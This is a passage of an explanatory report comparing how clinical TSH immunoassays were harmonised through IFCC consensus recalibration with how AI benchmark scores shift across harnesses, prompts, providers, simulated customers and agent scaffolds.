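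More recent evidence casts some doubt on sugar chains as the cause. *Progress Report of the IFCC Committee for Standardization of Thyroid Function Tests* (Thienpont, Van Uytfanghe and colleagues, 2014) compared 14 TSH assays on samples from 94 people with a wide range of thyroid conditions. (IFCC is the International Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine.) Each assay's results correlated at 0.995 or higher with a consensus value, and most assays showed no obvious deviations for particular samples or groups of patients. If the antibodies responded strongly to sugar chains, one would expect more scatter among patients with different diseases. The committee took these results as support for the idea that current assays are "glycosylation blind", meaning their antibodies bind TSH regardless of its sugar chains.

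The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The samples ran from 0.04 to 80 mIU/L, and over such a wide range the highest results largely determine the correlation. An error of 20% at 2 mIU/L would barely affect it. The lack of visible deviations is better evidence, but the study left out pregnant women and people with severe illness outside the thyroid, whose samples are known to cause problems in some immunoassays. It also compared patients' samples only with one another, so it did not test whether assays respond to patients' TSH in the same way as to the pituitary extract in the ampoule.

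The cause therefore remains uncertain, but the committee's findings give some hope that recalibration could reduce the disagreement. If an assay's results are too high or too low by a similar proportion for nearly all patients, a suitable calibrator could correct most of them. It would not correct results affected by unusual interference, such as those of the patient described earlier whose blood contained antibodies against TSH.

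### Testing whether a material is commutable

NIBSC warns that the standard is "not fully commutable with patient samples in all TSH immunoassays" and encourages users to check whether it suits their assay. *Standardisation and harmonisation of thyroid-stimulating hormone measurements* (2024), a review published after WHO adopted the fourth standard, attributes the historically poor agreement between assays to this shortcoming of the WHO materials.

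A Chinese study, *Comparability of thyroid-stimulating hormone immunoassays using fresh frozen human sera*, shows how such a check works, although it tested two commercial control materials rather than the WHO standard. Laboratories use these materials to monitor their performance. The researchers measured both materials and 29 patients' sera on eight assays, then compared one Siemens assay with each of the other seven.

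They applied two criteria. Under the first, from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute, they plotted the logarithms of the patients' results on one assay against those on the other, fitted a line, and drew a band around it that should contain 95% of further patients' results. A control material passes if its point falls inside the band. The materials were commutable for three of the seven pairs of assays.

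The second criterion, from the IFCC, compares the difference between two assays on the control material with their average difference on patients' serum. The researchers calculated the gap between these two differences and added a margin for uncertainty. The material passes if the whole range stays within a fixed limit, which they set at about 24% based on how much TSH naturally varies in people. By this criterion, the same materials were commutable for five of the seven assay pairs.

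The two criteria can disagree because the first depends on how much patients' results scatter, while the second depends on a limit that the researchers choose. Under the first, a poor material can pass if the differences between two assays vary erratically from patient to patient, because that widens the band, but even a small deviation fails if the assays agree closely. Under the second, with a limit of 24%, the standard in the invented example could pass if the researchers measured it precisely enough, even though it leaves patients' results 20% apart. A label of "commutable" therefore means little unless readers know which assays and limit the researchers used.

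After the researchers corrected for the general difference between assays, the control materials read, on average, between 42% below and 12% above the values expected from patients' serum. If a laboratory treated the 42% shortfall as an assay error and scaled up its results to correct it, patients' results would rise by 73%. The study used only two concentrations of control material, so these figures may not hold across the whole range of TSH.

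### Why TSH has no reference procedure

A reference measurement procedure would let manufacturers calibrate their assays without the ampoule. Researchers could use the procedure to find the true TSH concentration in ordinary serum samples, and manufacturers could calibrate to those samples instead. In educational material from 2019, the American Thyroid Association says this kind of standardisation requires a clear definition of the substance and a reference measurement that can be expressed in SI units, such as the kilogram and the mole.

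Thyroxine meets both requirements. It is a single small molecule, and a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, can measure it directly. The IFCC's reference procedure for free thyroxine (T4) first uses a membrane to separate the free hormone from its binding proteins.

TSH is hard to define because a procedure could count every form of the molecule or only the forms that stimulate the thyroid. The choice matters for patients with a damaged pituitary, who may release TSH that antibodies recognise but that has little effect on the thyroid. A test of biological activity and an immunoassay could give these patients very different results, and both results could be correct because the tests measure different things.

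There is also very little TSH to measure. The mass of extract in the WHO ampoule suggests that a normal TSH of 2 mIU/L is very roughly a third of a microgram per litre of serum, divided among many forms. Van Uytfanghe and colleagues explain that mass spectrometry could in theory tell these forms apart, but current instruments are not sensitive enough to detect the rarer ones well.

In 2014, Thienpont and colleagues judged it "technically unlikely" that a reference procedure for TSH would be available in the short to medium term, and none has come into use since. Limited funding for reference systems is one obstacle, according to Badrick and colleagues, who also report that procedures take a long time to develop and that academic laboratories offering reference measurements cannot keep up with demand. They describe the variety of forms a protein can take as a problem for protein tests in general.

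Manufacturers still lack a plentiful calibrator that behaves like patients' serum in every assay. The WHO standard is widely available but does not behave this way. A panel of serum samples from the IFCC comes closer, but it is in limited supply. No reference procedure exists to measure the true TSH in those samples, so their values have to come from a consensus among the assays themselves.

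## How were TSH assays brought closer without a reference method?

Without a reference procedure to provide true TSH values, manufacturers can still check their assays against one another. Researchers estimate a consensus value for each sample in a large set from patients, and every manufacturer recalibrates to those values. Clinical chemists call this harmonisation, and reserve "standardisation" for results traced to a reference procedure or a suitable reference material.

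The IFCC set up a task force on thyroid tests in 2005, according to The Pathologist's *Time to Standardize Thyroid Function Testing*. The IFCC's Committee for Standardization of Thyroid Function Tests now does this work. The committee chose to harmonise TSH assays rather than standardise them.

### Finding a consensus

The committee calls its consensus value the all-procedure trimmed mean, where "procedure" means an assay. The simplest kind of trimmed mean is the average of the results for a serum after the most extreme ones are removed. If five assays give 3.4, 3.8, 4.0, 4.1 and 6.5 mIU/L, the ordinary mean is 4.36. Without the highest and lowest results it is 3.97, so a single outlier has little effect on the trimmed mean.

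Looking at one serum at a time wastes information, though. The 6.5 could come from an assay that reads high for everyone, or from something unusual in this patient's blood. Only the assay's results for other patients can show which. The committee therefore used a factor model, which fits all the assays and all the sera together:

result ≈ a + b × t

Here t is the consensus value for the serum, and a and b are the intercept and slope of the assay's own line. None of these numbers is known at the start, so the computer begins with rough consensus values, fits a line for each assay, uses the lines to improve the consensus values, and repeats the last two steps until the numbers barely change. Results far from their assay's line get less weight, and missing results get none.

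The fit cannot determine the overall scale. If someone raised every consensus value by 10% and reduced every slope to match, the model would fit equally well. The scale has to come from the assays' own results, so if all the assays read 10% high, the consensus values will be 10% high too.

The committee also tried the approach on data from a project to standardise insulin assays, and concluded that recalibrating to the consensus was equivalent to recalibrating to a reference procedure. That is encouraging, but errors that cancel out across insulin assays might not cancel out across TSH assays.

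### Recalibrating one assay

Suppose that an assay's results follow the line y = 1.15x + 0.05, where x is the consensus value. For a serum with a consensus value of 4.0 mIU/L, the assay reports 1.15 × 4.0 + 0.05, or 4.65. To correct the result, the manufacturer reverses the line:

x = (4.65 − 0.05) / 1.15 = 4.0

The manufacturer changes the values assigned to its master calibrators, the materials it uses to set the calibrators it sells. It measures the master calibrators in the same session as the patients' sera. A master calibrator labelled 10 mIU/L gives as much light as a serum that the assay reads at 10, whose consensus value is (10 − 0.05) / 1.15, or 8.65. The manufacturer relabels that calibrator 8.65 and adjusts the others in the same way, which changes patients' results accordingly.

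Unlike the WHO standard, the master calibrator does not have to behave like serum, because its new value comes from sera that give the same signal. The correction lasts only as long as the calibrator and the assay's reagents keep behaving the same way.

Recalibration also doesn't correct errors specific to one patient. Suppose another serum has a consensus value of 4.0, but interference makes the same assay report 5.2. Recalibration lowers the result to 4.48, which is still 12% too high.

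### From healthy donors to patients

The committee worked in four phases. In the first, 16 assays measured 40 sera from apparently healthy people. Thirteen of the assays had averages within 10% of the overall mean, but the highest and lowest averages were 39% apart, according to the *Report of the IFCC Working Group for Standardization of Thyroid Function Tests* (2010). Recalibrating to the overall mean could remove these differences. The working group thought only three of the 16 assays would particularly benefit from harmonisation.

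The researchers had done that recalibration themselves. In the second phase, manufacturers adjusted their own calibrators using another panel of sera from healthy people, and this also brought the assays closer.

Doctors most need reliable results when TSH is abnormal, so the third phase used samples from the 94 patients described earlier. In 2014, Thienpont and colleagues reported that one assay read 21% to 33% below the consensus, depending on the TSH level, and another read 8% to 12% above it. For TSH in the middle range, recalibration cut the spread between assays from 9.1% to 5.9%. Recalibration worked poorly for three assays when TSH was below 0.30 mIU/L, with some results still about 80% too low.

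The researchers had also judged 29 of the 1,218 results to be outliers and replaced them with values that fitted better. This protected the consensus from errors, but probably also made the assays look more consistent than they were.

### The 2017 trial

The fourth phase was the largest. Thienpont and colleagues collected 101 sera from thyroid clinics in Belgium, Japan and Australia and from two commercial suppliers. Their TSH concentrations ranged from almost zero to nearly 200 mIU/L. Fourteen manufacturers, each using one assay, measured every sample once on each of two days, in an order the committee had randomised. The committee sent them the consensus values, and each manufacturer calculated new values for its master calibrators by its own method, which it did not have to disclose.

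Recalibration reduced the spread of the assay means from 9.5% to 4.2% for TSH between 0.5 and 5 mIU/L. Before recalibration, Mindray's assay typically read 19.4% above the consensus and Fujirebio's 15.4% below it. Afterwards, no assay typically deviated by more than 8.4% in this range. Results improved less below 0.5 mIU/L, where typical deviations still ranged from 20.7% below the consensus to 15.9% above it.

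Roche's and Abbott's assays also moved closer together. A serum that read 4.5 mIU/L on Roche's assay and 4.1 on Abbott's would read about 4.5 and 4.6 after recalibration. The gap would shrink from 11% to about 2%, and Abbott's assay would give the higher result.

The trial set two limits, both based on how much TSH naturally varies in people. An assay's bias, its average deviation from the consensus, had to stay within 7.8%. The journal abstract by Thienpont and colleagues reports that 14 of 15 assays met this limit, while the article's text gives 13 of 14. The text is right, since only 14 assays took part and the supplement lists the bias of each. The exception was the assay from Maccura, a Chinese company. It read 6.6% low on average, but its margin of error reached 9.1%, so the researchers could not be confident that it met the limit.

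The second limit applied to total error, the deviation of a single result from the consensus. An assay passed if fewer than 5% of its results were more than 23.8% off. Eight of the 14 assays passed, and the other six had between 7% and 15% of their results outside the limit. The limit is loose, since it allows any result from about 3.0 to 5.0 for a patient with a consensus value of 4.0.

An assay can have almost no bias and still fail on total error if its results are too high for some patients' sera and too low for others. In *Implementation challenges*, a talk given for the committee, Van Uytfanghe (2015) explained that standardisation corrects an assay's average result, not individual ones. Since most immunoassays give consistent results when they remeasure a sample, she attributed most of the remaining scatter to differences between samples. To reduce it, a manufacturer would have to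 change the assay itself, for example by choosing other antibodies.

The researchers judged the corrections on the same 101 sera that the manufacturers had used to calculate them, which tends to make corrections look more effective than they are. Samples from the 120 healthy Americans discussed earlier provided a better test, because nobody had used them for recalibration. Manufacturers measured these samples at least six months later, and most had changed reagents by then. Even so, the new calibration cut the spread of assay means from 11.9% to 4.8%. The gap between the highest and lowest upper reference limits fell from 2.13 to 0.77 mIU/L.

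The table shows eight of the 14 assays. The deviations are medians for patients' sera with TSH between 0.5 and 5 mIU/L, and the upper limits come from the 120 Americans.

| Manufacturer | Deviation before | Deviation after | Upper limit before (mIU/L) | Upper limit after (mIU/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindray | +19.4% | +2.6% | 5.14 | 4.07 |
| Roche | +3.1% | +2.0% | 4.56 | 4.32 |
| Siemens | −1.6% | −1.6% | 4.23 | 4.23 |
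| Sysmex | −5.4% | +7.1% | 4.19 | 4.74 |
| Abbott | −7.0% | +4.5% | 3.88 | 4.36 |
| Maccura | −11.8% | −8.4% | 4.53 | 4.38 |
| LSI Medience | −14.9% | −5.4% | 3.01 | 3.97 |
| Fujirebio | −15.4% | −0.5% | 3.67 | 4.41 |

Recalibration did not help every assay. Sysmex's deviation changed from 5.4% below the consensus to 7.1% above it, and its upper limit ended up the highest of all. Siemens's assay was already so close to the consensus that its figures stayed the same.

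All of these improvements were hypothetical. The manufacturers recalculated their results as if they had changed their calibrators, but laboratories went on using the old ones.

### From paper to patients' results

Japan then put the new values into use. Hishinuma's *TSH Reference Interval Study in Japan* describes how ten manufacturers first checked their recalibrated assays on 120 healthy Japanese adults. The assays' average results ranged from 5.2% below the consensus to 7.3% above it. The organisers judged this close enough, asked every manufacturer to report harmonised values by the end of March 2021, and calculated one reference interval for all the assays, 0.61 to 4.23 mIU/L.

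For assays already on sale, the correction was to multiply each result by a fixed factor: 1.30 for LSI Medience's assay, 1.07 for Sysmex's, 1.00 for Siemens's, 0.98 for Roche's and 0.92 for the one from Tosoh, another Japanese company. Some patients' results would have changed noticeably. A TSH of 3.5 on LSI Medience's assay was normal according to the company's leaflet, which put the upper limit at 4.15, but the corrected result is 4.55, which is above the common limit.

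Progress elsewhere is harder to follow. Kratzsch, Baumann and colleagues (2021) reported in *The new Roche Elecsys TSH assay conforms with current IFCC C-STFT standards* that a new assay from one large manufacturer met the standards. But in 2023 Van Uytfanghe and colleagues still described harmonisation as unfinished, and noted that little had been published about the accuracy of thyroid assays since 2017.

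### A later check in the United States

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has since provided some of the missing evidence. *Evaluation of the Current State of Thyroid Hormone Testing in Human Serum* (Ribera, Sugahara and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 TSH assays on sera from 39 donors. The people running the assays did not know what each sample should read. The researchers used the mean of all the assays as the consensus value. They also counted how often all the assays agreed on whether a serum was below, within or above the reference interval, using each assay's own interval.

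All 17 assays agreed on 33 of the 39 sera. The researchers then simulated a recalibration by subtracting each assay's intercept and dividing by its slope, as in the earlier example. Before recalibration, the assays' median deviations ranged from 11.7% below the consensus to 16.0% above it. Afterwards, they ranged from 2.7% below to 1.9% above, but the number of sera on which all the assays agreed fell to 32.

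The two counts differ partly because they used different reference intervals. Each assay had its own interval before recalibration, but afterwards the researchers applied a common one, 0.606 to 4.32 mIU/L, to all of them. Two of the sera, at 0.644 and 0.696 mIU/L, were just above the common lower limit. Both had been normal on every assay by that assay's own interval, but small remaining differences between assays now put some of their results below the limit.

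Recalibration did not produce more unanimous verdicts, but counting only those hides some improvement, because a serum counts the same whether one assay disagrees or eight do. The published percentages imply that 30 of the 663 individual verdicts differed from the majority for that serum before recalibration, and 17 did afterwards. Eight of those 17 came from the two sera near the new lower limit.

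Ribera and colleagues credit the IFCC's work for the good agreement between TSH assays, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The most extreme assays were 39% apart in the 2010 report, about 35 percentage points apart in the 2017 trial before recalibration, and about 28 points apart in the CDC's comparison. The studies used different assays and samples, so the slow decline in these figures may not reflect better agreement.

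Manufacturers ran 16 of the 17 assays in the committee's trial, presumably with more care than a busy hospital can take. The gap between Roche's and Abbott's assays was far larger in Kalaria and colleagues' British laboratories than in the trial. Good agreement between manufacturers may therefore be weak evidence of agreement between hospitals.

### Free T4 has a reference method and agrees less well

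Free T4 has a reference procedure and TSH does not, yet free T4 assays agreed much less well than TSH assays in the CDC's comparison. All 21 free T4 assays gave the same classification for only 21 of 40 sera. This suggests that the lack of a reference procedure was not the main obstacle to agreement among TSH assays.

Seventeen of the 21 assays were immunoassays, and all of them read lower than the reference procedure, typically by 20.3%. The other four used mass spectrometry, as the reference procedure does, and typically read 4.5% low. The reference procedure measured 11.3 picomoles per litre (pmol/L) in one serum, which is normal, but 15 assays classed it as low. It measured 26.5 pmol/L in another, which is high, but 14 assays classed that serum as normal.

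Simulated recalibration to the reference procedure corrected nearly all of these errors. Twenty of the 21 assays then classed the first serum as normal, and all 21 classed the second as high. The number of sera that all the assays classed the same way rose from 21 to 33. The researchers calculated and tested the corrections on the same 40 sera, so the gain in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

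The counts for the two hormones are not quite comparable, because free T4 varies much less between healthy people than TSH does. Its reference intervals are therefore narrower, and the same percentage error matters more. Van Uytfanghe and colleagues list a desirable bias of no more than 2.3% for free T4 assays, compared with 10% for TSH. Comparing free T4 results before and after recalibration avoids this problem, and suggests that most of the disagreement came from calibration.

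Manufacturers had known about the problem for years. In 2014 the committee described a serum that measured 10.5 pmol/L on one free T4 assay and 15.8 on another, and would measure about 19 on both after recalibration. A change that large requires new reference intervals and could confuse doctors, which is one reason for the delay.

Some manufacturers may have started. For samples in the middle of the range, the typical free T4 result was 37.7% too low in 2017 and 16.8% too low in 2022, although the assays were not all the same. In a 2024 survey by the College of American Pathologists, the instruments with the highest and lowest free T4 results still differed by 37.8% on average.

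A reference procedure brings results closer together only after manufacturers recalibrate to it. Likewise, publishing an agreed reference for AI scores would not bring developers' scores closer together unless the developers or their readers used it to adjust them.

### A consensus can be wrong

The free T4 results also show the main weakness of relying on consensus. Without a reference procedure, a committee might have averaged the 17 immunoassays and recalibrated each one to the average. The assays would then have agreed well, but on values about 20% too low, and no one could have detected the error from the data. TSH assays could share an error in the same way.

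The consensus also depends on which assays contribute to it. In 2017 the committee calculated one set of values from 11 assays and another from only four (Abbott, Roche, Siemens and Tosoh). The two sets differed by 0.6% on average, but by more at the extremes. The serum with the most TSH had a consensus value of 172 mIU/L from the 11 assays and 193 from the four. The lower reference limit was 0.56 mIU/L when results were recalibrated to the four assays. It would be about 8% higher with the 11-assay values, a difference slightly larger than the bias the trial allowed.

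The committee and the manufacturers chose the values from four assays, partly to save blood.

### Keeping the scale steady

Each donor gave only about 50 millilitres of blood, and after 14 manufacturers had measured every sample twice, the panel was almost used up. The committee had prepared for this with a second panel of 95 sera. The four assays measured both panels in the same run, so both sets of values are on the same scale. The committee plans to repeat this process, making each new panel before the old one runs out.

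This works only if the assays that link the panels stay stable. If they drift together between one panel and the next, the scale drifts with them. Supplies remain limited, and the committee is working on a further TSH panel, according to LabMed, a British professional body.

A recalibrated assay can also drift away from the consensus, because manufacturers regularly make new batches, or lots, of reagents and calibrators. In the CDC's study, one clinical laboratory used the same assays as a participating manufacturer. For free T4 they used the same lots, and their results did not differ significantly. For TSH they used different lots, and the manufacturer's results were typically 7.7% below the consensus while the laboratory's were 1.8% below it. One pair cannot show how common such differences are, but a gap of about six percentage points is comparable with the deviations that remained in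 many assays after recalibration in 2017. To keep such gaps small, manufacturers would have to check new lots against patients' serum as well as their own calibrators.

### One scale, several reference intervals

Thienpont and colleagues caution that even with more uniform reference intervals, a single interval would not suit everyone, because populations differ. After recalibration, the reference interval for the 120 Americans was 0.56 to 4.27 mIU/L, very close to the Japanese one. The similarity may be partly luck. With only 120 people, the 90% confidence interval for the American upper limit ran from 2.86 to 5.69 mIU/L, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference between the two countries.

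Harmonised assays may still give different results for pregnant women and severely ill people, whom the committee also left out of the 2017 panel. These patients may need differently designed assays. For most other patients, harmonised assays would make it easier to tell whether two reference intervals differ because of the people tested or the machines used.

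## How much does an AI score change when the model stays the same?

Clinical chemists measured how far TSH assays disagree by running the same serum on all of them. The equivalent test for AI keeps the model fixed and changes the prompt, the harness or the company that runs the model. These changes can shift a score by one percentage point or by 80. The shifts are usually smallest when a current model answers a simple set of questions, and largest when a model works as an agent.

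### Two scores for LLaMA 65B

In 2023, Meta's LLaMA 65B model had published scores of 63.7% and 48.8% on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores and attributes the gap to different harnesses. With so many questions, the standard error is only about 0.4 points, so chance can't explain a 15-point gap.

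The higher score came from HELM, a harness built at Stanford University. The lower one came from the harness of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, which the company Hugging Face used for its public leaderboard. Hugging Face explained in a blog post that the two programs read the model's answer differently. HELM let the model write the next token (a word or part of a word) and marked the answer correct if that token was the right letter. EleutherAI's harness calculated how likely the model was to write each complete answer, including both the letter and the text, and counted the most likely one as the model's choice.

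The scoring method can change whether an answer is marked correct, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the right answer is C, and the model has a 40% chance of writing the letter C and a 35% chance of writing A. The chance that it then writes the answer's exact text is 60% after C and 80% after A. HELM would record C, the more likely letter, which is correct. EleutherAI's harness would compare the probabilities of the letter and text together, which are 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 for C and 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28 for A, and record A, which is wrong.

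Both harnesses used the same questions and answer key but produced different scores, much as two TSH assays that share a WHO standard can give different results for the same patient. Batzner and colleagues keep both scores as valid records in their database of evaluation results.

Strict rules about answer format can also make a score understate a model's ability. Epoch AI recorded scores of 13% to 15% for three older models on GPQA-Diamond, although guessing among four options would give 25%. The models often failed to write the answer in the required form, and the harness gave no credit for those questions.

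### Prompts, temperature and 198 questions

Current models handle such rules better. Epoch AI compared the defaults in four public programs, then tested how prompts and temperatures affect the scores of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Two of the programs use prompts that require the letter on the last line, and one of these also includes an instruction to think step by step. The third program's prompt has different wording but a similar step-by-step instruction, and the fourth has only an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with only 198 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so some or all of the difference could be chance.

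The difference between two such scores has a standard error of √(3.0² + 3.0²), or about 4.2 points, so a gap must reach about 8.3 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Picking the highest and lowest of several scores also exaggerates the gap. If four settings were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest and lowest scores would differ by about 6 points on average, which is the whole range Epoch AI found. A benchmark would need about 770 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real six-point difference between two settings.

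This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because every setting was tested on the same 198 questions. If the questions were hard, all the scores would fall together, and the gaps between them would change less than the scores themselves. Four runs with each prompt should usually be enough to detect a six-point effect on these particular questions. It is harder to establish whether the prompt would have the same effect on other science questions, and repeating the same 198 doesn't help much.

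Epoch AI's reruns with unchanged settings varied over a similar range, and they are more convincing than the formula. Prompts could still shift the score by two or three points without anyone noticing, but an effect as large as the one seen with LLaMA would have shown up.

### Developers' scores and independent runs

A developer could choose favourable settings for its own model, so independent runs provide a useful check. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA-Diamond results with published scores for eight models, each from a different developer. The seven scores published by developers ranged from 0.2 points below Epoch AI's result, for DeepSeek R1, to 2.8 points above it, for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Mistral had not published a score for the eighth model, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. That score was 2.7 points below Epoch AI's own.

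None of the differences was statistically significant, but with standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a test on one model could detect only a gap of about 4 to 6 points or more. Six of the seven developers' scores were higher than Epoch AI's, and the average across all seven was 1.1 points higher, which may be due to chance or a slight advantage from the choice of settings. Still, the gaps are small enough that a reader who compared the developers' figures directly would seldom be far off on this benchmark.

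Sometimes the same model gets noticeably different scores from different evaluators. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI suspected that the settings differed but couldn't identify how, because scores are often published without the prompt and temperature.

### Repeating a published test

The models in these comparisons answered the same questions, but the questions can differ when someone repeats an older test. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, which is a collection of tests as well as a harness, and compared their results with the official ones answer by answer.

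On one benchmark, which tests whether two records describe the same item, the official and repeated runs had no examples in common. Both had followed the same HELM recipe, but a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the same recipe produced a different set of examples. On a reasoning benchmark, the official answers from the model Pythia were all blank and scored zero. The rerun produced actual answers, a few of them correct, so the published zero was due to a fault in running the model.

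On a benchmark of factual questions, about 92% of the marks matched. Batzner and colleagues think random word choices explain the rest. If 8% of marks change, the total can move by at most 8 points, and by much less if some answers go from wrong to right and others from right to wrong.

Published scores for one open model can also vary with the company that runs it. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon report on training an open model, collects several examples. Qwen3.5-122B has three published scores on AIME 25, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems: 92.92% from Red Hat, 90.36% from NVIDIA and 89.48% from the carmaker Li Auto. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the highest and lowest scores differ by about one problem.

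The gap is larger on Multi-challenge, which tests whether a model follows instructions over a long conversation. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.29% in NVIDIA's report and 45.34% on the benchmark owner's leaderboard. In February 2026, the owner replaced 54 of the questions and the AI judge that marks the answers, and the lower score comes from this revised test. If NVIDIA used the older version, the two scores come from different tests with the same name.

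### The company that serves the model

Several companies may run the same open model on their own computers and sell access to it. Epoch AI tested open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs for each. Every model's score varied with the provider, though some varied more than others.

Many of the causes were ordinary faults, such as some providers refusing requests when traffic was heavy, returning blank answers or cutting long ones short. If a provider failed to answer 10% of the questions, a model that would otherwise score 77% would get about 69%. In this test, Epoch AI tried each question up to three times and marked it wrong if every attempt failed. In its regular evaluations, it normally keeps retrying until no errors remain, so a careful evaluator should see smaller differences than those in this test.

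Other faults are harder to spot. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, did not send Amazon's service the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort, although it answered normally each time. Newer models had more trouble than established ones, but readers most want independent scores just after a model's release.

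The programming interface can also affect the score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and a widely used standard one. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both companies have a reason to promote their own interfaces, so independent tests would be better evidence.

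Sometimes the model itself has changed. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replace a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, without telling users or changing its name. OpenRouter could also serve versions of a model that store these numbers with different precision. A difference between two scores may then come from the model rather than the test, as it might if a laboratory's second sample came from another patient.

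### A simulated customer

Some agent benchmarks use a second AI model to play a customer. Chang and colleagues tested how much the choice of that model affects scores on Tau2-Bench, a successor to tau-bench. They ran four models in three lines of business, with each of three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as the customer. They kept everything else the same, and each model attempted every task four times. The table gives the results for retail.

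| Model under test | Customer: Sonnet 4 | Customer: Sonnet 4.5 | Customer: Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rufus-Air (early version) | 69.1% | 84.6% | 86.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 68.2% | 82.2% | 86.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 57.0% | 74.8% | 80.7% |
| INTELLECT-3 | 68.4% | 73.7% | 75.7% |

When Sonnet 5 replaced Sonnet 4 as the simulated customer, GLM-4.5-Air gained 23.7 points and INTELLECT-3 only 7.3, so GLM-4.5-Air went from 11.4 points behind INTELLECT-3 to 5.0 points ahead. Scores were highest with Sonnet 5 in all 12 combinations of model and business, which may be because it plays a clearer or more patient customer. The higher scores don't show that the results are closer to how the agent would do with real people.

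The models' ranking varied less than their scores. In telecoms, the ranking was the same with all three customers, although Rufus-Air's score ranged from 75.4% to 95.4%.

### Scaffolds

Changing the scaffold can produce gaps this large even when the tasks and the customer stay the same. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, Epoch AI reported that switching scaffolds changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. The difference between two scores on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. But they are the largest Epoch AI found, and a typical change of scaffold would change the score less.

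Evaluators sometimes cannot run all the tasks, which adds a smaller uncertainty. OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks because of problems with its test environments. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine entries that all used Claude Opus 4.6 on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The best entry, with a scaffold called ForgeCode, scored 79.8%. The worst scored 58.0% with Claude Code, a scaffold made by the model's own developer, Anthropic. A developer's own scaffold therefore doesn't always get the best score from its model. The leaderboard is not a controlled experiment, though, and some teams may have worked harder than others to tune their scaffolds to its tasks.

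These effects can be larger than the differences between competing models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repair tasks, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with one shared scaffold, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. The highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 55.4% with Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points and nearly twice the range across all six models. The same paper lists xAI's Grok 4 at 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified with an academic scaffold and 72% to 75% with xAI's own. The close match between developers' and independent scores on GPQA-Diamond therefore doesn't extend to agents.

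Kapoor and colleagues made a more systematic comparison in a project called HAL, which ran nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 task attempts in total. They built one general-purpose scaffold and compared it with specialised ones. The specialised scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce published research.

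If the two scaffolds were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the specialised scaffold would win at least 11 of 12 comparisons about 0.3% of the time, and at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time. The evidence from CORE-Bench is therefore much weaker. Some comparisons used the same model at two levels of reasoning, so they were not fully independent.

*Stop Comparing* gives HAL's scores for individual models on the shortened SWE-bench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the specialised scaffold and 34% with the general one. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's scores were nearly 48 points apart. The shortened benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the 34-point gaps for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each have a standard error of about 9 points. The scaffold clearly mattered, but its true effect on either model could easily be 20 points or 50.

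HAL's records of the agents' work show some of the ways a scaffold or test environment can lower a score. On three benchmarks, agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in about 40% of the tasks they failed, though they might have failed some of those tasks anyway. On AssistantBench, a test of online research, the benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models then explained why they had no answer, and the benchmark marked the explanation as a wrong answer.

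A faulty scaffold can also raise a score. Kapoor and colleagues found that one scaffold for tau-bench included real test tasks among its examples, so they discarded all the results from that scaffold.

Changing the scaffold doesn't always change the score. Batzner and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 had the same accuracy with two scaffolds on CocoaBench, another agent benchmark, although one scaffold cost less and was faster on average. A scaffold that helps one model can also hurt another, so an average effect is a poor guide to how a particular scaffold will affect a particular model.

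### Memory on ARC-AGI-3

The largest gaps come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on it. ARC Prize's results list shows that score without naming a harness. ARC Prize, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, says the 100% came from a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and that the same model scored 70.3% with the Standard harness.

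GPT-6 Astra had already scored 99.9% with the adapted harness two months earlier, which left almost no room for improvement. With the Standard harness, the newer model scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra. A reader who saw only the adapted-harness scores could reasonably have concluded that the two models were equally good at these games.

The gap also depends on how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort with both harnesses.

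| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
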